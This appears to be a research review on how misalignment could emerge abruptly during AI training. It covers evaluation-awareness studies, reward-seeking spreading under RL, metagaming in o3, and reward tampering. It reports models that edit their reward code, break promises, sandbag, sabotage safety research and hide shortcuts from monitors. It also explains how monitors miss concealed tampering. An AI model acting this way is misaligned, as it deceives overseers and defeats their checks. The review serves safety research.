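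This example shows a weakness in graphs that plot failure against model size. Human brains barely changed over those 100,000 years, so on a graph of behaviour against brain size, modern history is a vertical line. An AI that accumulates knowledge while it runs could change just as much without getting any larger. Byrnes guesses that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that people will waste that time.

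Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge argue that alignment generalises further than capability, because people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Somebody who doesn't know how to make a plague can still be against making one, and an AI that has learned this preference can apply it to skills nobody has yet. Byrnes replies that this holds if the AI's motivation is robust, which is the point in dispute. He thinks close supervision would help, because developers need not be absent as Ev was for 100,000 years. But he doubts that people will stay involved in every step once an AI can make progress without them.

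### Seeing a turn coming

If a turn depends on abilities that grow smoothly, developers might be able to predict it. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued this from seven tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Accuracy on these tasks jumps at a certain model size, but the probability that models assign to the correct answers rises smoothly well before the jump. Perez and Nanda suggested tracking the probability of deceptive or power-seeking outputs in the same way. They later clarified that a rising trend might show whether such behaviour will appear, but not when.

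Critics of this work raised two good objections. The first was that it showed smooth curves for tasks where accuracy jumps, but not for tasks where accuracy stays flat. If both kinds of task have smooth curves, a developer can't use the curves to tell which to worry about. The second was that larger models can give more probability to right and wrong answers alike. In one case from the research on emergent abilities, the two probabilities rose together until training reached about $10^{22}$ operations, and only then separated. A model that gives a deceptive sentence a higher probability than its predecessor did may simply be better at writing sentences.

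In *Common Arguments Regarding Emergent Abilities*, Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the result people care about, but says he has seen no substantial evidence that one can. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since used hints to provide some evidence for school mathematics. Nobody has an equivalent for tampering, where developers would need to know what partial success looks like. Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent jumps in vision models by changing only the scoring, so a poor measure could also mislead developers.

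Developers could also learn from an early failure in a weak system. Jermyn (2022), in *It Matters When the First Sharp Left Turn Happens*, argues that a first turn near human-level capability would be dangerous because researchers would not have been able to study deceptive systems beforehand. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage failure, so that the first turn happens where it can do little harm. An early failure would give good warning if weak and strong systems fail for the same reasons, but much less if the later failure depends on self-knowledge that the weak models don't have.

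### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is easier to measure than the rest of situational awareness. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used a probe to look for evaluation awareness inside 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity on 203 short questions that contrast testing with deployment, and took the average difference between the two conditions as a direction. They then measured how far each of 400 other prompts moved the model's activity along that direction. They repeated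 this for every layer and kept the best result.

They report a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies its awareness by a fixed factor. They measure awareness as the distance of AUROC from 0.5, which can never exceed 0.5, so the law must break down at some size. The law also rests on few models within each family. Apart from Qwen, they list five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. The largest Gemma departed from its family's trend. Changing the template that formats conversations also substantially changed the GPT-OSS model's score, though its size stayed the same.

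The Qwen models did not become more aware with size, and Chaudhary and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they suspected that Qwen had seen test data during training. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe and source of test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. Gemma 2's AUROC fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. With 400 prompts, sampling noise would typically shift a score by about 0.025, so it probably doesn't explain these changes.

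Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. The models could not complete them from their opening words, and predicted them less well than similar prompts. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though the training data may have included more general text about AI testing. The two papers agree on Qwen's results but not on whether to exclude them. Qwen models are the only ones that both papers test, so awareness could rise across families as a whole while falling within Gemma 2.

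A probe shows that researchers can extract information from a model, but not that the model uses it. Manek therefore also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. The smallest Llama had the highest probe score, 0.873, but only 51% of its readable answers were correct. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was right 77% of the time, compared with 51% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

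Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, relied mainly on asking 37 models to read chat transcripts and judge whether each came from a test. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. At 0.07 per tenfold increase, a model would need to be about 270 times larger to gain 0.17. Since instruction tuning is one stage in training a single model, an ability that rises slowly with size may rise steeply during training.

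| Study | Models | Measure | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 15, up to 70 billion parameters | Best internal probe | Power law, excluding Qwen |
| Manek | 11, up to 32 billion | Best internal probe, and direct questions | Up and down in Qwen 2.5, down in Gemma 2 |
| Nayan and colleagues | 37, up to 32 billion | Judgements of chat transcripts | About +0.07 AUROC per tenfold increase |

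These judgements may depend heavily on a prompt's format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like either a benchmark or casual conversation. The best score dropped to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it tended to label anything that looked like a benchmark as a test.

The choice of probe matters just as much. Manek's probe, trained on questions from outside the benchmark, scored 0.660 on a Gemma 2 model of this size. Nayan and colleagues trained a different probe on part of the benchmark itself. It scored at least 0.98 on reworded versions of prompts it had not seen, even though the rewording cut the model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A low score with Manek's method may therefore mean that larger models represent the difference in another way, rather than not at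 all.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. This counts against the idea that self-knowledge arrives as one general insight, at least in models of this size. But recognising a test is a small part of understanding one's situation, and none of the measures tested whether a model knew how its limits were enforced. The three studies also used open models much smaller than the most capable systems, so they can't rule out a change at larger scales.

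### A graded ability with a threshold of use

Evaluation awareness could grow smoothly and still produce a fairly sudden change in behaviour. Suppose that interference always succeeds in real use and always fails in a test, and that the two are equally common. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for complying, 3 for success and −5 for failure, interference pays when the agent is more than 75% sure that its situation is real. It gets a noisy clue in each situation. If the clues follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ widths apart, then

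$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad P(\text{interfere in real use}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln 3}{d}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below $x$. Raising the penalty for failure from 5 to 37 raises the required confidence to 95% and replaces $\ln 3$ with $\ln 19$.

| AUROC | Interferes in real use, if it must be 75% sure | If it must be 95% sure |
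|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.70 | 13% | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 37% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 62% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 76% | 46% |

In this calculation, the agent becomes almost 70 times as likely to interfere as its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which is only a modest improvement in its ability to recognise a test. The rise is steep but isn't a single jump, because some situations give clearer clues than others. In tests, the rate stays at or below 7% at every level of ability. The dispute over format matters because an agent with a true AUROC of 0.714 would interfere in about 16% of real uses, compared with about 1% at 0.622.

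To find such a threshold, a developer could estimate how confident an agent is that its situation is real for each prompt, and plot its behaviour against that confidence. If there is a threshold, behaviour would change little up to some level of confidence and sharply above it. A habit triggered by test-like wording could produce the same pattern, so the developer should also change the stakes. If the agent is weighing risks and benefits, a harsher penalty should move the sharp change to a higher level of confidence, whereas a change caused by habit would stay at the same level.

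The closest existing experiments tell models what kind of situation they are in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied 18% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. An agent waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave should have become less careful when told that the situation was real, so the models probably treated both statements as reasons for caution. But a bare statement may not have convinced them, and they had little to gain by complying.

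Nayan and colleagues also changed the internal signal directly in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Pushing the signal towards "test" or "real use" in three layers affected how well the model recognised tests, how it classified prompts, and how often it complied with harmful requests. Random changes of the same size had no such effects. Weak changes to a single layer in other models had almost no effect. This is good evidence that one internal signal can affect several behaviours, as the argument about shared failure requires. The results don't establish a threshold, because the weak and strong interventions used different models and different numbers of layers. Increasing the signal in small steps within one model, while measuring several limits in the same runs, would show whether the limits fail at the same signal strength.

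## How reasoning about the grader spreads during training

An agent that can recognise its grader won't necessarily reason about it, but RL may train it to. If the agent scores better when it thinks about how its work will be graded, RL makes such reasoning more common, even if nobody meant to reward it. The reasoning can spread at a steady rate throughout training and still seem to appear suddenly.

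### Steady growth that looks sudden

Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts at its tasks that show the habit. The simplest description of its spread is the logistic equation

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = kp(1-p)$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $k$ measures how strongly training favours the habit. Growth is slow when the habit is rare, because there is little of it to reinforce, and slow again when it is nearly universal, because there is little left to replace. The log-odds of the habit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by the same amount $k$ at every step. The table shows what happens if the habit starts at one attempt in a million and $k$ is 0.01.

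| Training step | Share of attempts with the habit | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | −13.8 |
| 460 | 0.01% | −9.2 |
| 920 | 1% | −4.6 |
| 1,380 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,840 | 99% | 4.6 |

The log-odds of reasoning about the grader rise linearly, but on a graph its share looks flat for 900 steps and then rises sharply. The share takes as long to grow from one in a million to 1% as from 1% to 99%.

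A larger sample reveals the habit earlier. A developer who reads 100 attempts at each stage can expect to find the first example at about step 920, which is 460 steps before the habit appears in half of all attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the first example should appear at about step 460, which is 920 steps before that halfway point. Samples of 10,000 should contain about 10 examples at step 690 and about 100 at step 920. If $k$ stays constant, the developer could use those two counts to predict the halfway point to within about 70 steps.

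### What the straight line assumes

The forecast depends on $k$ staying constant, and an equation from evolutionary biology shows what that requires. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that spread during RL although the reward never mentions them. They compare these traits to the floppy ears that appeared in silver foxes after the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness. Let $s$ be how strongly a given answer to a given prompt shows a trait, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over everything the model produces. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$. The change in the average is then

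$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. The first term, selection, is positive if training favours answers that show more of the trait. The second term covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, because the same text shows the trait equally whichever version of the model wrote it.

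For a habit that is either present or absent, the selection term works out as

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without the habit. This has the same form as the logistic equation, with $k = \omega_1 - \omega_0$. The equation is therefore always true if $k$ can change from step to step, but the log-odds follow a straight line only if the advantage stays the same as the habit spreads.

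There is a good reason to think it might not. Suppose a single adjustable number, the log-odds itself, controls the habit, and training follows the plain gradient of the average score. The model learns that the habit pays only from attempts that show it, so learning is very slow while the habit is rare. In this case, $k$ is itself proportional to $p(1-p)$, and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

for some constant $a$. With $a = 1$, the habit takes about a million steps to grow from one in a million to 1%, and then only 108 more to reach 50%. A developer who measured it at 0.1% and 1% and drew a straight line through the log-odds would expect the halfway point about 1,800 steps later, and would be wrong by a factor of 17.

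The starting point also matters much more under the plain gradient than under the logistic equation. With $k = 0.01$, a habit that starts ten times as common reaches half of all attempts 230 steps sooner under the logistic equation, which is about a sixth less time. Under the plain gradient, it gets there in a tenth of the time. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, discusses rich-get-richer dynamics in its own model of how a starting point shapes RL. A real language model may not follow either rule, because each update changes millions of numbers and affects many habits at once.

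Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation, not either of these growth rules. They began with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they could calculate everything exactly. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait more common among good answers spread, and one more common among bad answers declined, though neither affected the reward.

They then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed when the hint did. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the latter no better than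 a random guess among four options, changing the hint made almost no difference. Deference rose from almost none to almost complete somewhere between 25% and 50%, but the researchers tested too few levels to show how sharp the change was.

The Price equation accounted for the changes in deference to within 0.033 on average, on a scale where 1 means that the model always follows the hint. But it requires the probability of each answer after the update, so developers can apply it only after the training step. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way of accounting for changes, not forecasting them. In their last experiment, they followed 15 features of a larger model's internal activity over 20 updates on school maths problems, and the equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. Most of the features that the training favoured or suppressed levelled off after three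 to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving, so a forecast that extended their early trends would have been wrong within a few updates.

### A critical level of training diversity

A separate question is why thinking about the grader should earn a higher score, since a model can do well without it. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every situation in training and never represent a reward. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, offers a mathematical model of when training should favour reward-seeking over such task-specific skill. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning.

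The post's model of training divides the AI's attempts into those that are reward-seeking and those that are not. For each training environment, it tracks the share of attempts that are reward-seeking and how well each kind scores. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves faster the more often the AI makes it, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. In the model, getting better at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking attempts, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic.

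In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it scores better from the start and the task-specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level but improves faster. Adding environments can favor reward-seeking, because a trick that works in one environment may be useless in the next, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of them. Many versions of the model have a critical diversity, which is the number of environments above which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. If reward-seeking is rarer to begin with, more environments can make up for it. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line.

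A simple example shows how such a boundary can arise. Suppose the habit follows the plain-gradient rule with $a = 1$ and starts at one in a million, so it needs about a million steps to take over in one environment. If the task-specific skill catches up after 10,000 steps, the habit loses its advantage long before it can take over. Now suppose that 100 environments, trained side by side, all reinforce the same habit, while the task-specific skills don't transfer. The habit then spreads 100 times as fast and takes over in about 10,000 steps, just as the other skills catch up. The critical diversity is therefore about 100 environments. If the habit starts at one in ten million instead, the critical diversity rises to about 1,000. Under the logistic equation, the same tenfold drop in the starting value would raise the critical diversity by only a sixth.

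The result is the same if the developer divides a fixed amount of training among the environments. The habit spreads no faster than it did in one environment, but each task-specific skill gets a hundredth of the practice and takes 100 times as long to catch up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts a similar effect using a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Under this framework, more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

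The evidence for *Physics of RL* comes only from simulations of its own equations. The simulations placed environments at random points in a space of four or 100 dimensions, let skills transfer between neighbouring points, and varied the starting conditions. Reward-seeking still increased with diversity, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the task-specific skills. As a proper test, the post proposes training language models on environments where reward-seeking has a known advantage, then measuring how well each kind of skill transfers and whether reward-seeking spreads as predicted.

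Readers questioned whether reward-seeking has the advantages it has in the model. One argued that skills are hard to learn, so an AI wouldn't acquire reward-seeking if it only worked by drawing on task-specific skill in every environment. Another suggested that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find. These objections matter because the critical diversity exists only if reward-seeking transfers well enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

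A reader pointed out that planning ahead is different from treating the grading process as something that can be changed. An AI without foresight might alter its reward by accident, earn a high score and do it more often, while one with excellent foresight might pursue a badly written reward ruthlessly and never consider rewriting it. The author replied that the post's model distinguishes only between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. A reward-seeker might even behave well when no grader is present, by asking what a good grader would reward. For the separation assumption, this means that thinking about the grader puts it in the agent's picture of the world, but the agent may never alter it.

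### Metagaming in OpenAI's o3

The best record of the habit spreading in a commercial model comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of o3's RL training that came before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or whether anyone can see that it used a forbidden tool. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is wrong or reaches no conclusion about whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use.

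On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. OpenAI had not trained it on any such tests, so the habit must have come from elsewhere in its training. The model never made this remark on engineering tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. The rise from 2% to 20.6% is a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. If the log-odds had risen linearly, about half as much training again would have brought the share to 50%, but two data points are not enough to show that the rise was linear.

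In Log Falsification, a test in which an agent is under pressure to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also began to search its workspace for a grader it assumed was there. It used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to someone or something overseeing the task from outside. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only by extensive manual reading, so an automatic search for the word "grader" would have missed some of the increase.

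In one experiment, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was taking a test of its abilities. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, scoring below that threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. This is some evidence that metagaming responds to incentives and isn't just a phrase the model learned to repeat.

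More metagaming did not necessarily mean more misbehaviour. In many of these tests, the rate of misaligned actions was already high and either stayed high or rose. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers, the rate fluctuated over training but ended close to where it began. A model that reasons about oversight may conclude that it should behave, that it can misbehave without consequences, or that the grader will reward it for following a harmful instruction.

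Later training, including safety training, had very different effects across tests. Between the end of this RL stage and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the test with an incentive to do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader in Log Falsification or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

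Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Metagaming also doesn't necessarily make a model behave better in tests than elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. How a model interprets a test's purpose may explain part of the difference.

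### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Written reasoning can mislead because a model may act on a belief it never mentions, or mention one that doesn't affect its behaviour. A better test is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 from different points in its RL training, again without safety training.

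The researchers wrote two sets of made-up documents in the style of news articles and academic papers. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each set. Instilling a belief this way has an advantage over stating it in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a trap.

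Using two authorities rules out some simpler explanations. If a model had only read that its grader likes a certain style, it might adopt that style because it assumed its users would like it too, or just because the documents had mentioned it so often. The measure is therefore the difference between the two copies. If $f$ is one style and $\neg f$ the other, and $G$ and $D$ are the grader and the other authority, then

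$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other authority doesn't. The second is how often it uses $f$ when it believes the reverse. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities and 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader.

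The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late versions of o3 when averaged over 14 coding tests and three features of style, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The gap between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The same method gave a more striking result for honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish its task without the tool.

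| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise, if it believes the grader rewards finishing | If it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would have seemed very honest if tested under the second belief and very dishonest if tested under the first. Documents about honesty probably made the subject more salient to the model whichever side the grader took, since both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking in the early version. But that affects both columns, so it can't explain why the gap grew.

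Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the work, describes two open models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's grader gap on one feature of style from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also judged to have learned the hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three other models, each to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model favored the one it had been trained to please.

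The measure therefore seems to detect what it should, but the trend may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to take it past a critical diversity, which would fit the toy model. But the effect would also be absent if something peculiar to o3's training had caused the original trend.

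A developer who found the habit might have trouble removing it with more training. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give the same answers and earn the same scores. The difference $\omega_1 - \omega_0$ in the Price equation is then zero, and selection on the score doesn't make the habit rarer. If the grader makes mistakes that a reward-seeker can predict, the difference is positive and the habit spreads. Punishing bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader punishes. Højmark and colleagues add that a wider range of training tasks may not help, because a competent reward-seeker can do well on those too.

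### From thinking about the grader to tampering with it

None of the experiments on o3 gave the model a chance to rewrite its own reward. Denison and colleagues tested this earlier in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put it in a workspace with the code for its own reward. The model had never had that opportunity in training, but it edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 attempts.

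A rate of 0.14% is small but well above the starting point in the logistic example. If training rewarded such edits with $k = 0.01$, they would appear in half of all attempts after about 660 steps. Denison and colleagues designed the series of tasks to lead the model towards tampering. Their experiment therefore shows that cheating can generalise to tampering, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

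MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real RL that were vulnerable to those cheats. As the model learned to hack its rewards, it also began to do worse on tests unrelated to coding scores. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage safety research, including the study's own code. Several kinds of limit weakened during the same stretch of training, as they would if they shared a cause.

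The model's broader misalignment seems to have depended more on how it understood cheating than on the cheating itself. When the researchers changed the training prompt to say that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A developer who counted only hacks would have seen no difference between this model and the one trained with the original prompt. Højmark and colleagues regard this technique, called inoculation prompting, as a partial remedy that can still lead a model to generalise badly.

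Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two of the same kinds of misalignment test on o3 during its RL training and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, even though metagaming was rising. This is evidence that a model can think more and more about its grader without becoming broadly misaligned. It is weaker evidence against MacDiarmid and colleagues' result, because successful reward hacking, the supposed cause of the wider misalignment, remained very rare in that part of o3's training.

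## Whether failure would give visible warning

Researchers could count how often o3 reasoned about the grader as this became more common during training, because the model wrote much of that reasoning down. But a warning is useful only if something measurable changes before the failure, developers can see the change, and somebody acts on it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, only about half of failures come with a useful warning ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

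The dispute over whether failure would be gradual or abrupt is mostly about whether anything changes beforehand. But if nobody checks the signal that shows the change, a failure that builds up over months is still abrupt for the people who have to respond to it.

### Sudden changes with and without precursors

Research on climate and ecosystems offers a theory of when sudden changes have precursors. Some happen because a stable state slowly becomes less stable. Imagine a ball in a bowl that is gradually getting flatter. The ball stays near the bottom until the bowl has no sides left, but after each nudge it takes longer to roll back. This is critical slowing down. Near the resting point, the ball's distance $x$ from the bottom roughly follows

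$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed of recovery and $\sigma\,dW$ stands for random nudges of typical size $\sigma$. Recovery takes a time of about $1/\lambda$, and the variance of $x$ is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ falls from 2 to 0.2, the recovery time and the variance both become ten times as large, although the average position hasn't moved. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed using such signs to detect approaching changes in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

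Variance alone can be misleading, because larger disturbances also raise it. A model whose behaviour becomes more erratic may be closer to a sudden change, or its developers may have given it a wider range of tasks. Recovery time is a better sign because it doesn't depend on the size of the disturbances, $\sigma$.

If a habit spreads by logistic growth, as reasoning about the grader might, training would remove it more and more slowly before it began to spread. Suppose training at first works against the habit, so that its growth rate $k$ is −0.01 per step. If the habit appears by chance in 1% of attempts, training cuts it to 0.1% in about 230 steps. If changes to the tasks have moved $k$ to −0.001, the same cut takes about 2,300 steps. The habit is still rare and declining, but $k$ is close to zero, above which the habit would spread. A developer could test for this by teaching a copy of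 the model the habit and timing how long training takes to remove it. The test could give a false alarm, because training that follows the plain gradient of the average score removes any rare habit slowly, even one that it strongly disfavours.

An agent that chooses between options may stop complying without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. In the threshold model, a consistent agent complies until its chance $q$ of interfering successfully passes 0.75, and then it interferes. A rising $q$ makes interfering more attractive but doesn't make compliance less stable, because the agent compares the two options rather than drifting from one to the other. If it were disturbed at $q = 0.70$, it would return to compliance as quickly as it did at lower values of $q$.

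*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012) describes two other ways a system can change suddenly without its stable state disappearing. In one, noise-driven tipping, an unusually hard shove knocks the ball out of a bowl that hasn't changed shape. Breaches that depend on repeated attempts are similar. If every run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the runs just before the first breach look like all the others. A developer can estimate the overall risk but can't use a trend to predict when the breach will come.

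In rate-driven tipping, conditions change faster than the system can adjust. Suppose a security team can fix ten weaknesses a week, and each new model can exploit 40 that the last one couldn't. If a new model arrives every eight weeks, the team catches up with four weeks to spare. If one arrives every three weeks, the backlog grows by ten with each release. Testing any single model for long enough would show that the team can control it. The growing backlog would be a warning, but only to someone who compared it across releases.

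### Hidden progress in small networks

In some small neural networks, researchers have found gradual changes behind sudden learning. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to tell whether a few particular positions in a long string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks had to learn which positions mattered. Their accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped. Before the jump, each update had carried a faint signal about the relevant positions, and the networks' weights had gradually amplified it, so the jump was not the result of a lucky guess.

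Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a similar network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but remained poor at the rest for thousands more. Then its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly perfect. The researchers found that the finished network treated numbers as rotations around a circle. They measured how much it had relied on rotations at earlier stages by removing either that mechanism or everything else. The mechanism had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums barely changed. The rapid improvement came afterwards, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

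These results show that a score can stay flat while a model makes steady progress, even when the score is continuous. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after studying a network that had already learned to add. Howe's forecasts for small language models also depended on knowing what to look for. A developer watching for an agent's first attempt to interfere with the enforcement of its limits has no earlier example to study, unless the same failure has already happened in another model.

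### When the visible rate falls as the true rate rises

Even if failure has a precursor, concealment can hide it. Suppose the share of runs in which an agent tampers doubles with each generation of models, while the monitor misses a growing share of that tampering. The visible rate is the true rate times the share the monitor catches.

| Generation | True rate | Share hidden | Visible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
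| 1 | 1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 4% | 70% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 8% | 90% | 0.8% |

Tampering becomes eight times as common, but the monitor's figures rise a little and then fall below where they started. The developers might reasonably conclude that their safety training was working. The visible rate rises only if the true rate grows faster than the visible share shrinks. From the third generation to the fourth, the true rate doubles but the visible share falls to a third of its previous level, so the visible rate falls by a third.

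All of this can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. The visible share also shrinks if models learn to write less about what they are doing, or if they find methods the monitor's designers didn't think of.

A second monitor that works differently can help estimate how many cases the first one misses. Suppose there are 10,000 runs of the fourth generation, with 800 cases of tampering. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning finds 80. Another, which compares files before and after each run, finds 200, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The first monitor has found a tenth of the second one's cases. If it also finds a tenth of all cases, the total is $80 \times 200 / 20 = 800$. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish. The estimate assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. If an agent that hides its reasoning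 also tends to hide its changes to files, the estimate will be too low.

### Google's training accident

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gave a real example of a warning signal weakening. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its behaviour. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

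Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The accident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model. The 61% is the fall in how often the model used words associated with hacking. Over the same run, features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

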